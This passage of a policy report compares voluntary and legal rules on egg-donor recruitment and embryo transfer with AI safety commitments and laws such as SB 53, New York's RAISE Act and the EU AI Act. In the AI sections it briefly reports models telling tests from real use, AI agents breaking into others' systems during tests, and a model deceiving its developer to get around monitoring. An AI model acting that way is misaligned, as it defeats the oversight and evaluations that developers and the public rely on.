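They also show that the FDA allows clinics much less discretion than ASRM does. After its inspection, the Dallas clinic rewrote its procedures so that a donor who admitted a risk factor could still pass if the clinic judged the risk of disease negligible. A doctor might well think this sensible, and much of ASRM's guidance leaves room for such judgment. The FDA rejected the new procedure because the regulation makes a donor with a listed risk factor ineligible, whatever the doctor thinks. The agency had read the procedure closely enough to object to individual sentences, whereas nobody appears to have read the listed agencies' fee schedules as closely.

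### California's law on advertisements

California offers the closest thing to a direct comparison because it made an existing ASRM recommendation compulsory. The California Legislature's *AB 1317* (2009) requires anyone who advertises for egg donors and offers payment to include a prescribed notice about the possible health risks. Assembly Member Block, who introduced the bill, hoped the notice would prompt women to consult a specialist before donating, according to the California Legislature's *Staff Analysis of Assembly Bill 1317* (2009).

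The notice is mild, and an advertiser could comply by pasting in one short paragraph. Its text, in California Code's *Oocyte Retrieval For Fertility Treatment* (2010), says that not every applicant becomes a donor and that not every donor receives the advertised sum. On health it says, "As with any medical procedure, there may be risks associated with human egg donation." It does not name ovarian hyperstimulation or any other complication.

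The law also has an unusual exemption that lets a business leave out the notice if it registers with ASRM and certifies that it follows the guidelines. A business that uses the exemption while violating the guidelines commits false advertising. California thus attached legal liability to a voluntary promise. Because the guidelines ask for a mention of risk in any advertisement that mentions money, a registered agency that didn't mention risk in such an advertisement would seem to lose its exemption. On that reading, every advertisement in California that mentioned money should have mentioned risk in some form, under either the notice requirement or the guidelines.

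Alberta, Berry and Levine (2014), in *Risk Disclosure and the Recruitment of Oocyte Donors*, examined 435 advertisements to see whether the guideline or the law made a difference. Alberta-Sherer, the lead researcher, later explained that the advertisements came from one week of Craigslist postings in November 2011, across the 50 largest metropolitan areas. Of the 424 that offered payment, 68 mentioned risk to the donor. The standard was generous, since an advertisement passed if it used the word "risk" to refer to the donor's own risk. One failed because the only risk it mentioned was that a donor with a recent tattoo or piercing might infect the recipient or the child.

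Advertisements placed in California were more likely to mention risk than those placed elsewhere, but Alberta and colleagues still describe the California rate as "quite low". They also found disclosure more common among businesses subject to ASRM's guidelines. The difference can't have been large if Klitzman's figure, that 85% of SART-registered advertisers didn't follow the guidelines, comes from the same advertisements. The law and the guidelines both seem to have led some advertisers to disclose risks, but neither changed what most of them did.

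The comparison can't show how much of the difference the law caused. The researchers collected their advertisements about two years after the law passed and had no earlier ones from California to compare them with, so Californian businesses may already have been more forthcoming before it. Businesses based in California also disclosed risk more often than others when they advertised in other states, which Alberta and colleagues call a modest "halo effect". An agency that has written the notice for Los Angeles may reuse it in Phoenix, which could explain this effect. General conscientiousness is a less likely explanation, given that two-thirds of the West Coast websites in Keehn and colleagues' sample paid donors for their traits.

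California seems to have made little provision for enforcing the law. The legislature's staff marked the bill "non-fiscal", so they evidently did not expect it to pay for inspectors. The chapter creates no register of advertisers and sets no fine for leaving out the notice. The state's general law against unfair business practices might cover an offender, but someone would have to bring a case. *Risk Disclosure and the Recruitment of Oocyte Donors* records in an endnote that Block wrote to California's Attorney General in August 2010, less than a year after the bill passed, to urge an investigation. The outcome of that request is unclear, but the advertisements from November 2011 show no sign of enforcement.

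The exemption has become harder to police since then. ASRM's website still listed the registered agencies in June 2012, but *Risk Disclosure and the Recruitment of Oocyte Donors* notes that the society had removed the list by the time the study was ready for publication. Klitzman's 2016 description of a public list was therefore probably out of date. The exemption was still in the California Code in January 2025. Without a public list, a woman who sees a Californian advertisement with no warning can't easily tell whether the advertiser is exempt or breaking the law.

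Disclosure of risks on Craigslist had hardly changed by 2020, when Lake and colleagues found that 6 of 40 advertisements (15%) mentioned any risk, compared with 16% in 2011. Their sample was small and covered the whole country, so it is weak evidence about California in particular. Their statement that no American law regulates informed consent in egg-donor recruitment is more telling. A bioethics paper, *Egg donation advertisements* (2025), likewise refers to an absence of explicit regulations on such advertising and proposes borrowing federal rules for other medical advertisements. Both statements may refer only to federal law. Still, if specialists writing on the subject can overlook California's law, many advertisers probably have too.

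### The 1992 law on success rates

The Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992 requires clinics to report their pregnancy success rates each year to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes them. A clinic that fails to report pays no fine. At worst, the CDC publicly lists it as a clinic that did not report. *State Assisted Reproductive Technology Model Legislation* (2024), a set of draft bills from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter state laws, fairly criticizes the act because it "lacks a strong enforcement mechanism". Yet about 90% of clinics were reporting as of 2024.

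That is far better than California's result, though the penalty is hardly more severe. The most likely reason is that clinics benefit from reporting. Patients choosing a clinic want to know its success rate, and a clinic missing from the federal tables has to explain why. SART already collects treatment data from its member clinics, so for most of the industry the federal requirement adds little work. By contrast, an advertiser who adds a health warning gains nothing and may lose applicants. Many of these clinics would probably publish their results anyway, so the 90% shouldn't be credited to the law's binding status alone.

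Even with high participation, the figures can be unreliable. The CDC audits a sample of reporting clinics each year, which should catch some invented or mistaken results. But a clinic can raise its success rate by turning away patients who are unlikely to conceive. Its report would then be accurate but still mislead patients. An auditor who checked the reported cycles against the medical records would find nothing wrong, because the patients the clinic turned away had no cycles to report.

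### What legal force adds

On this evidence, making a rule binding does not by itself produce compliance. California's advertisers ignored a legal duty they could have met by adding one paragraph. Advertisers in other states, where the same step was a recommendation, ignored it only somewhat more often. SART's clinics, by contrast, mostly followed the optional rule against trait-based payment. Expulsion from SART, if it ever happened, might hurt a clinic more than a warning letter from the FDA.

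Legal force gives an outsider the right to inspect. SART can question its members, and researchers can read what a business publishes, but neither could have entered the Nevada clinic and compared a donor's summary with the laboratory's report. The law could provide for inspections of agencies whether or not they had signed any agreement, but it currently does not do so for agencies that only recruit and match donors.

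It is harder to say whether inspection then changes behaviour. The four letters are discouraging, but they come only from clinics where it failed. Clinics that corrected their faults after a first visit, or took care because they expected one, would not appear in them. The gaps of two to four years between the findings in the table do suggest one weakness, since a clinic that promises to retrain its staff can expect a long wait before anyone checks that it has.

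## Has an optional fertility guideline ever changed practice?

In 2000, twins, triplets and larger sets made up 53.1% of the infants born through IVF and related treatments in the United States, according to *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance*, a yearly CDC report. By 2024 the share was about 5%. Congress never limited how many embryos a clinic could transfer to a patient's uterus, but ASRM and SART have had a guideline on the number since the late 1990s. Embryo transfer is therefore the best case in American fertility medicine for the view that optional rules work.

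### Why clinics transferred several embryos

Many embryos fail to implant, so transferring more of them raises the chance that at least one implants. If each embryo implants with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a pregnancy from *n* embryos is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of triplets from three embryos is *p*³.

| Chance that each embryo implants | Pregnancy from two embryos | Pregnancy from three | Triplets from three |
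|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 51% | 66% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 12.5% |

With poor embryos, a third adds eight percentage points to the chance of pregnancy and almost no risk of triplets. With good ones it adds about as much risk of triplets as chance of pregnancy. A habit that made sense in the early years of IVF therefore became dangerous as laboratories improved. (The formula ignores embryos that split into identical twins, which is how two embryos can produce triplets.)

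The Guttmacher Institute describes a CDC study of more than 35,500 procedures from 1996. Among women in their twenties, the live-birth rate peaked at 43% with two high-quality embryos. Transferring a third embryo doubled the share of multiple births from 23% to 46%.

Patients still had reasons to ask for more embryos. An attempt cost over $12,000 on average in 2004, according to HealthDay's *Fewer Women Having Triplets or More* (2004), and many patients paid for it themselves. Some were also happy to have twins. But women carrying several babies are more likely to deliver early and to have underweight or disabled children.

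### How the limits tightened

The first guideline, which HealthDay dates to June 1997 and CDC researchers to 1998, allowed the transfer of three embryos for women under 35 with good prospects, four for the average patient and five for those with poor prospects. In 1999 ASRM cut the limit for women under 35 with good prospects to two, according to Mother Jones' *Medical Groups Recommend the Transfer of Fewer Embryos in Fertility Treatments* (2006). The 2006 edition recommended one embryo if possible for women under 35, and two at most. In 2017 the societies extended the single-embryo recommendation to women under 38 with good prospects, and to patients of any age whose embryo had tested as chromosomally normal.

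The current edition, ASRM's *Guidance on the limits to the number of embryos to transfer* (2021), keeps those recommendations but remains permissive for older women. A patient of 41 or 42 with poorer prospects may receive up to five cleavage-stage embryos (two or three days after fertilisation) or three blastocysts (five or six days), which are more likely to implant. A clinic may exceed the limits on "rare occasions" if it records why.

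SART can also audit a clinic and expel it if it keeps breaking the limits. The 2009 edition set a trigger for an audit: a rate of triplet-or-larger pregnancies more than two standard deviations above the average for SART clinics, two years in a row (reproduced in West Coast Surrogacy, 2009). This would catch an outlier, but if every clinic transferred too many embryos, the average would rise and no clinic would stand out.

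### The fall in triplets, then twins

The proportion of IVF transfers that used three or more embryos fell from 79% in 1998 to 24% in 2011, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Rates of multiple births and multiple embryo IVF procedures have decreased* (2013). Twin births took longer to decline. In 2012, 58.6% of fresh transfers used two embryos and only 20% used one, according to Kissin, Kulkarni and colleagues' *Embryo transfer practices and multiple births resulting from assisted reproductive technology* (2015), which analysed CDC data covering nearly every American IVF procedure that year.

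| Year | Twins or more, as a share of IVF infants | Triplets or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 53.1% | 8.9% |
| 2012 | 42.1% | 2.0% |
| 2018 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 2024 | about 5% | about 0.1% |

The 2024 row covers only SART's clinics. Its source, ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026), counts births instead of babies. Twins were 2.6% of births and triplets 0.04%. About 79% of transfers were elective single transfers, in which the clinic used one embryo although it had others available.

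### How often clinics exceeded the limits

Kissin and colleagues found that 94.5% of fresh transfers in 2012 were within the 2009 guideline. SART's members complied in 94.7% of cases and non-members in 89.7%, so clinics that had never accepted the guideline followed it almost as often as those that had.

Another study of the same period seems to contradict this. *How compliant are in vitro fertilization member clinics in following embryo transfer guidelines?* (2016) examined 59,689 first cycles at SART clinics in 2011 and 2012. Among women under 35 receiving blastocysts, 71% of transfers broke the guideline.

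The disagreement is mostly about what the guideline required. For young women with good prospects, it recommended transferring one embryo but allowed two. Kissin and colleagues count two as compliant, while the 2016 study appears to count it as a breach. In Kissin and colleagues' own data, 64.4% of these patients received two blastocysts, so the stricter reading would produce a similar failure rate. Under the more lenient reading, clinics could transfer two embryos and still comply, which explains why 93.4% of the multiple births from fresh transfers of patients' own embryos followed compliant transfers.

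*Embryo transfer practices in the United States* (Jungheim, Ryan and colleagues, 2010) surveyed clinicians at SART clinics in December 2008. Of the respondents, 94% said they routinely followed the guideline, but 52% of that group said they would depart from it if a patient asked.

The delay in moving to single-embryo transfer caused harm. In *Adherence to embryo transfer guidelines in favorable-prognosis patients*, Gingold, Fazzari and colleagues (2022) studied patients under 35 with a good prognosis between 2014 and 2016. Only 55% of patients having fresh transfers received a single embryo. When clinics transferred more than one, 55% of live births were premature, compared with 20% after single transfers.

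### Did the guideline cause the change?

The evidence that embryo transfer guidelines changed practice is mainly about timing. *Assisted reproductive technology practice patterns and the impact of embryo transfer guidelines* (2007) followed more than 536,000 cycles at SART clinics from 1996 to 2003 and found that the number of embryos transferred fell most steeply immediately after the societies published guidelines. The share of clinics that transferred two embryos to most of their patients under 35 rose from 3.3% in 1996 to 49.9% in 2003. But the number transferred fell every year, and the guidelines reached all clinics at once, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without them.

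The most serious rival explanation is that embryos improved. According to figures reprinted in American Medical News (2004), the live-birth rate for women under 35 rose from 30.7% to 35.2% between 1997 and 2001, while clinics were transferring fewer embryos. Unless the patients had changed, each embryo must have become more likely to succeed. Jamie Grifo, a past president of SART, told HealthDay, "A lot of us started working on this before the guidelines," and credited technology that let doctors choose better embryos. Improved freezing also helped, because a patient whose first embryo fails can try a stored one without another egg retrieval.

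The later move to single transfers doesn't fit the guideline's timing well. The guideline's limits did not change between 2009 and 2013, but elective single transfers among women under 35 rose from 7.4% in 2009 to 28.5% in 2014, according to the 2014 edition of the CDC's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance*. ASRM's 2021 guidance reports that the twin rate among successful patients under 38 fell from 23% in 2014 to 12.4% in 2017, and most of that fall must have come before the stricter 2017 edition could have had much effect. A defender could argue that ASRM had encouraged single transfers since 2006 and that doctors took time to respond. That may be true, but if the guideline gets credit for slow changes as well as sudden ones, almost any trend would count as evidence that it worked.

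Practice changed abroad too. In Spain, three-embryo transfers fell from 42.3% of fresh transfers in 2002 to 1.6% in 2018, according to the review *Single-embryo transfer*. This suggests a shared cause, such as technology, although European professional societies were also campaigning against multiple pregnancies. Kissin and colleagues report that Sweden, Belgium and Australia acted more directly, by paying for IVF on condition that patients with the best prospects received one embryo, and that multiple births fell markedly.

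State insurance mandates are easier to test because some states have them and others don't. *Insurance mandates, embryo transfer, outcomes* found that clinics in states with comprehensive mandates transferred 0.21 to 0.29 fewer embryos per cycle. This effect is real, but it is too small and occurred in too few states to explain the national change. Mandates may not even have reduced multiple births overall. Zaresani and Schmidt (2020), in *Generosity of Health Insurance Coverage*, compared states over four decades and estimated that multiple births were 26.9% higher in states with the most generous coverage than in those with none. Patients in the most generous states received fewer embryos per cycle, but many more people had treatment.

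Reporting rules probably discouraged single-embryo transfers at first, because the 1992 law made clinics' success rates public and gave clinics a reason to transfer an extra embryo. Starting with the 2014 data, SART's own reports have shown first, later and total transfer attempts separately, as Pacific Fertility Center's *Updated IVF Reporting Guidelines Shed light on Fertility Clinics' Success* (2016) explains. A clinic that transfers one embryo and later succeeds with a frozen one can now show both results. This change may have sped up the move to single transfers, which had already begun.

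Fear of legislation is the hardest explanation to assess, because none of these studies measures it. ASRM does respond to such threats. Tennessee legislators proposed a bill in 2025 that would have restricted how many embryos a clinic could fertilise, and ASRM (2026) describes how it helped to write a milder alternative. The governor signed the alternative in May 2026, and clinics there now need SART membership for state certification. This shows that a society used its standards to help prevent a stricter law, but not that doctors in 1999 transferred fewer embryos because they feared legislation.

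Doctors who give drugs to stimulate ovulation without IVF cannot choose how many embryos will form. Contemporary OB/GYN (2013) quotes a researcher who thought that these treatments were at best holding steady on multiple births while IVF improved. A general fear of lawsuits or legislators should have affected both kinds of treatment, so the contrast is some evidence against that fear as the explanation for IVF's improvement. The contrast can't show whether the guideline or better embryos caused the improvement, since treatment with ovulation drugs alone benefited from neither.

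No study has shown that the guideline caused the fall in multiple births or separated its effect from that of better embryos. Most plausibly, better laboratories made it practical to transfer fewer embryos, and the guideline sped up the move away from transferring three or more. In the later move from two embryos to one, the guideline seems to have followed practice at least as much as it led it.

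### The octuplets

In January 2009 Nadya Suleman, aged 33, gave birth to octuplets in California. Her doctor, Michael Kamrava of Beverly Hills, had transferred 12 embryos, six times the norm for a woman her age according to ABC13's *State medical board revokes Octomom doc's license*.

ASRM expelled Kamrava later that year, but he could still practise because ASRM does not issue medical licences. ASRM also tightened its guideline on exceptions. A patient with poorer prospects could now receive only one embryo more than the limit, and the clinic had to record the exception and its warnings to her.

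The Medical Board of California can revoke a doctor's licence. It revoked Kamrava's from July 2011, two and a half years after the octuplets' births, overruling an administrative judge who had recommended five years' probation. The board had to show negligence because no strict standard on embryo numbers bound doctors, as a fertility specialist told the Los Angeles Times in *Octuplets doctor could still lose medical license* (2011). It also relied on his treatment of two other patients, including a woman whose abnormal test result he had failed to flag months before another doctor found that she had ovarian cancer. Such penalties are rare. California had 122,000 doctors with active licences, and the Los Angeles Times' *California medical board revokes license of 'Octomom' doctor* reports that the board had revoked nine licences for gross negligence in the previous fiscal year. The board was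 therefore unlikely to pursue the thousands of transfers that used two embryos where one would have been enough.

### Why the donor guidelines fared worse

The embryo guideline had several advantages over ASRM's guidelines on egg donors.

| | Embryo-transfer limits | Donor guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule bound | SART's member clinics | Member clinics, and agencies that signed |
| Whether clinics or agencies reported results | Yes, to SART and the CDC | Not what they paid donors |
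| Whether compliance cost revenue | Less and less, as embryos improved | Potentially, for agencies competing for donors |
| Whether doctors agreed | Mostly | Less relevant, because agencies are not run as medical practices |

Membership may matter least of the four, given how closely non-members followed the embryo limits. Reporting looks more important. Clinics tell the CDC how many embryos they transferred and how many babies were born, and yearly audits cover 7% to 10% of clinics. SART could therefore use the reported data to find a clinic with too many triplets. It had no such data on donors' pay, and listed agencies often broke their promise about pay.

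Doctors also had a professional reason to accept the embryo limits, because they could see what a triplet pregnancy did to their own patients. An egg donation agency, by contrast, sees little of a donor's medical complications.

Over time, it became clear that clinics gave up little by following the guideline. According to research that ASRM cites in its 2021 guidance, clinics that used more single transfers in 2013 had fewer multiple births and no significant loss in live births.

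Transfers using donor eggs show how much the patient's costs can still matter. Egg donors are young, so the embryos implant readily and one is usually enough, but the recipient has paid for a donor as well as for IVF. *Do donor oocyte cycles comply with ASRM/SART embryo transfer guidelines?* examined 13,393 such cycles from 2011 and 2012, in the same SART registry and under the same guideline. Only 28% of blastocyst transfers complied with a strict reading of the guideline. Among pregnancies from noncompliant transfers, 53% were multiple, compared with 2% from compliant ones.

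## What have AI developers promised, and what does the law now require of them?

AI developers made their first joint safety promises to a government in July 2023. No American law required them to have a safety policy until January 2026, when California's requirement took effect. New York will require one from January 2027. The European Union has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025. Much of the content of the American laws comes from the earlier promises.

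### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of signing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

All sixteen accepted the same eight commitments:

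1. Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), including help with weapons and cyberattacks.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.
4. Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated content.
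6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a model's limits, but the seventh commitment includes "empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to be doing. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to score the companies. They also point out that some commitments suited some signers badly, such as protecting model weights for a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

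The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company that trailed OpenAI could therefore release a much better model than its last one without the commitments applying, as long as the new model didn't surpass the industry's best. The September version covered such releases by comparing each company's new models with its own most advanced model. Neither version covered models already on the market.

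The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments. They remained in place after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, and the signers said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. It isn't obvious whether that has happened, since California's law, for example, covers risk reports but not watermarks.

### The Seoul commitments

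In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, and a few others joined later. The signers were more international than those of the White House commitments, and included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea, as well as Elon Musk's xAI.

The Seoul text has less about good causes and is more specific about dangerous models. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

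On paper, this is a much stronger promise than anything in the White House list. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the signers did not agree on any penalty or inspector. ASRM, by contrast, gave every agency the same figure of $10,000. A guideline modeled on the Seoul text would have asked each agency to set its own maximum fee and never exceed it.

Companies did write the frameworks, some before Seoul. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025, although most risk management in the industry remained voluntary.

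### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. The details here come from the April 2025 version. Developers revise these documents often, and California now requires them to review theirs every year, so details go out of date quickly.

The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that might lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without human involvement.

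OpenAI then has to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. It runs automated tests, which it can repeat often, and follows them with slower studies, such as red-teaming by experts, when the results look worrying. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can let a novice try to make a pathogen with the model's help. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High threshold in biology, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies also released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

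Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, the model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development. For ChatGPT agent, the safeguards included a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a second, more capable model that checked them for dangerous content. OpenAI could also ban users who kept asking for such content.

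At OpenAI, an internal group of safety staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The company itself writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's.

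### A federal test programme that may be hard to refuse

The newest voluntary scheme in the United States dates from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the order called for a framework under which the government and selected partners could examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before its public release. Classified tests of a model's ability in cyberattack and defence determine whether it qualifies. The scheme covers only closed models, so it excludes those whose weights the public can download. The order also rules out reading the framework as a licensing system.

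CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The companies that attended the White House briefing know the terms, but outsiders don't, so they can't check whether a developer has kept its promise. ASRM's guidelines have faults, but they are public, so researchers could audit compliance with them from their desks.

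Declining may also be risky. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies can't realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk. Two events in June support her view. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its top models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Both happened before the framework was finished, so they don't show that the government punishes companies for declining it, but a developer deciding whether to take part would surely consider them. By contrast, an egg-donor agency that turned down SART's agreement lost only a free listing.

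### California's SB 53

California Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The legislature said it acted because, although the big developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and ...".

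The law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Large frontier developers have the main duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and risks from using models inside the company. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic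 risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions. Like large developers, they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

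The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

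高 reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. As SB 53 is worded, a break-in that injured nobody and did limited damage would not by itself seem to require a report to California. A developer might still report it, and the law encourages some voluntary reporting, but an official who relied on mandatory reports could miss events that most people would consider serious warnings.

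The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the biggest, it is negligible unless the Attorney General can show many separate violations. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing this penalty.

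SB 53 gives no official a right to enter a developer's offices or test its models. The state receives summaries, and the developer must keep unredacted copies of its published documents for five years. But the law does protect whistleblowers. GovBuddy's *SB 53* prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any complaint. These employees are the law's closest equivalent to FDA inspectors. An employee probably knows more about the company than a visiting official would, but she has to choose to risk her career by reporting a problem, while for an inspector reporting problems is part of the job.

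### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law largely copies California's. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Developers do not have to comply until it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they introduced the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General enforces these penalties, and private citizens cannot sue.

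The remaining differences mostly make New York's version stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the Act. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers need this office's agreement to depart from the three-monthly schedule for reporting internal risks, whereas in California they can choose a different schedule themselves.

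A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. This resembles the registration that the FDA requires of egg-donation clinics. Large developers share the cost of running the office, which gives the regulator a source of funding that California's law on donor advertisements never provided. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which may be a small sum for a large developer.

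New York's law leaves out California's whistleblower protections and has no inspection programme. The new office can issue further regulations, so some details may come later.

### Can Washington override the states?

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. A federal law could override all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

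President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law that overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one attempt at such a law in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws.

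Developers disagree about a national standard. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants states to pass similar laws first so that Congress can adopt the result nationwide. Anthropic opposes a federal law that overrides state laws unless it is at least as strong. If Lehane's plan works, California's 2025 rules could become the national ones, including their modest penalties and lack of inspections.

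### The European Union's duties

One chapter of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers providers of general-purpose models. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, help businesses that build on the model understand it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Some openly released models are exempt from some of these requirements.

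The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The EU sets no minimum revenue. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

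The European Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the three laws, only this one expressly lets officials examine the product, the same power that distinguished the FDA's rules from ASRM's. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them. The FDA has similar access to clinics, but its inspectors took four years to return to Louisville.

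### Promises with legal force behind them

The new laws combine optional and binding rules in two ways. The EU uses a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act. Providers that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance by other means.

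California's exemption for egg-donor advertisers that register with ASRM works similarly. The EU version is more likely to work because a regulator with real powers backs it and the Commission publishes the signers' names, whereas ASRM took its list down.

The American approach is to let a company write its own rules and then require it to follow them. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable for the same penalty as one that fails to report an incident. Under the White House and Seoul commitments, the same failure would only have embarrassed the company. The penalty addresses one of the main complaints about voluntary promises, that nothing happens to a company that breaks them.

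SB 53 leaves the content of the promise to the company. The FDA also requires clinics to write their own procedures, but it rejected the Dallas clinic's new one because the regulation fixes which donors are eligible. SB 53 has no equivalent standard. It requires a framework to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't specify how low they should be or what safeguards must follow. The Attorney General could presumably object if a developer left out a topic or ignored a threshold it had set, but it is much harder to see grounds for objecting that a threshold is too high.

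Enforcement might weaken some promises. A company whose framework commits it to a particular test before every release violates that framework if it skips the test, so its lawyers may prefer to promise "appropriate testing". A company can also amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and some developers have weakened theirs. However, even a vague framework is public, so journalists, customers and employees can compare it with a rival's. New York's requirement for detail may also help, depending on how the new office interprets it. A law that specified the thresholds would avoid the problem, but the technology changes faster than legislators can amend a statute. It is reasonable to let developers set the first standards, but there is a risk that legislators will never set their own.

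The EU's code uses this method too. Signers of its safety chapter must write their own framework and submit it to the AI Office, which can ask whether the framework satisfies the Act and whether the company is following it.

### The AI rules beside the egg-donation rules

The table gives SART's clinics and the agencies separate rows, because only the clinics accept ASRM's guidelines as a condition of membership.

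| Rule | Who writes it | Who may decline it | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
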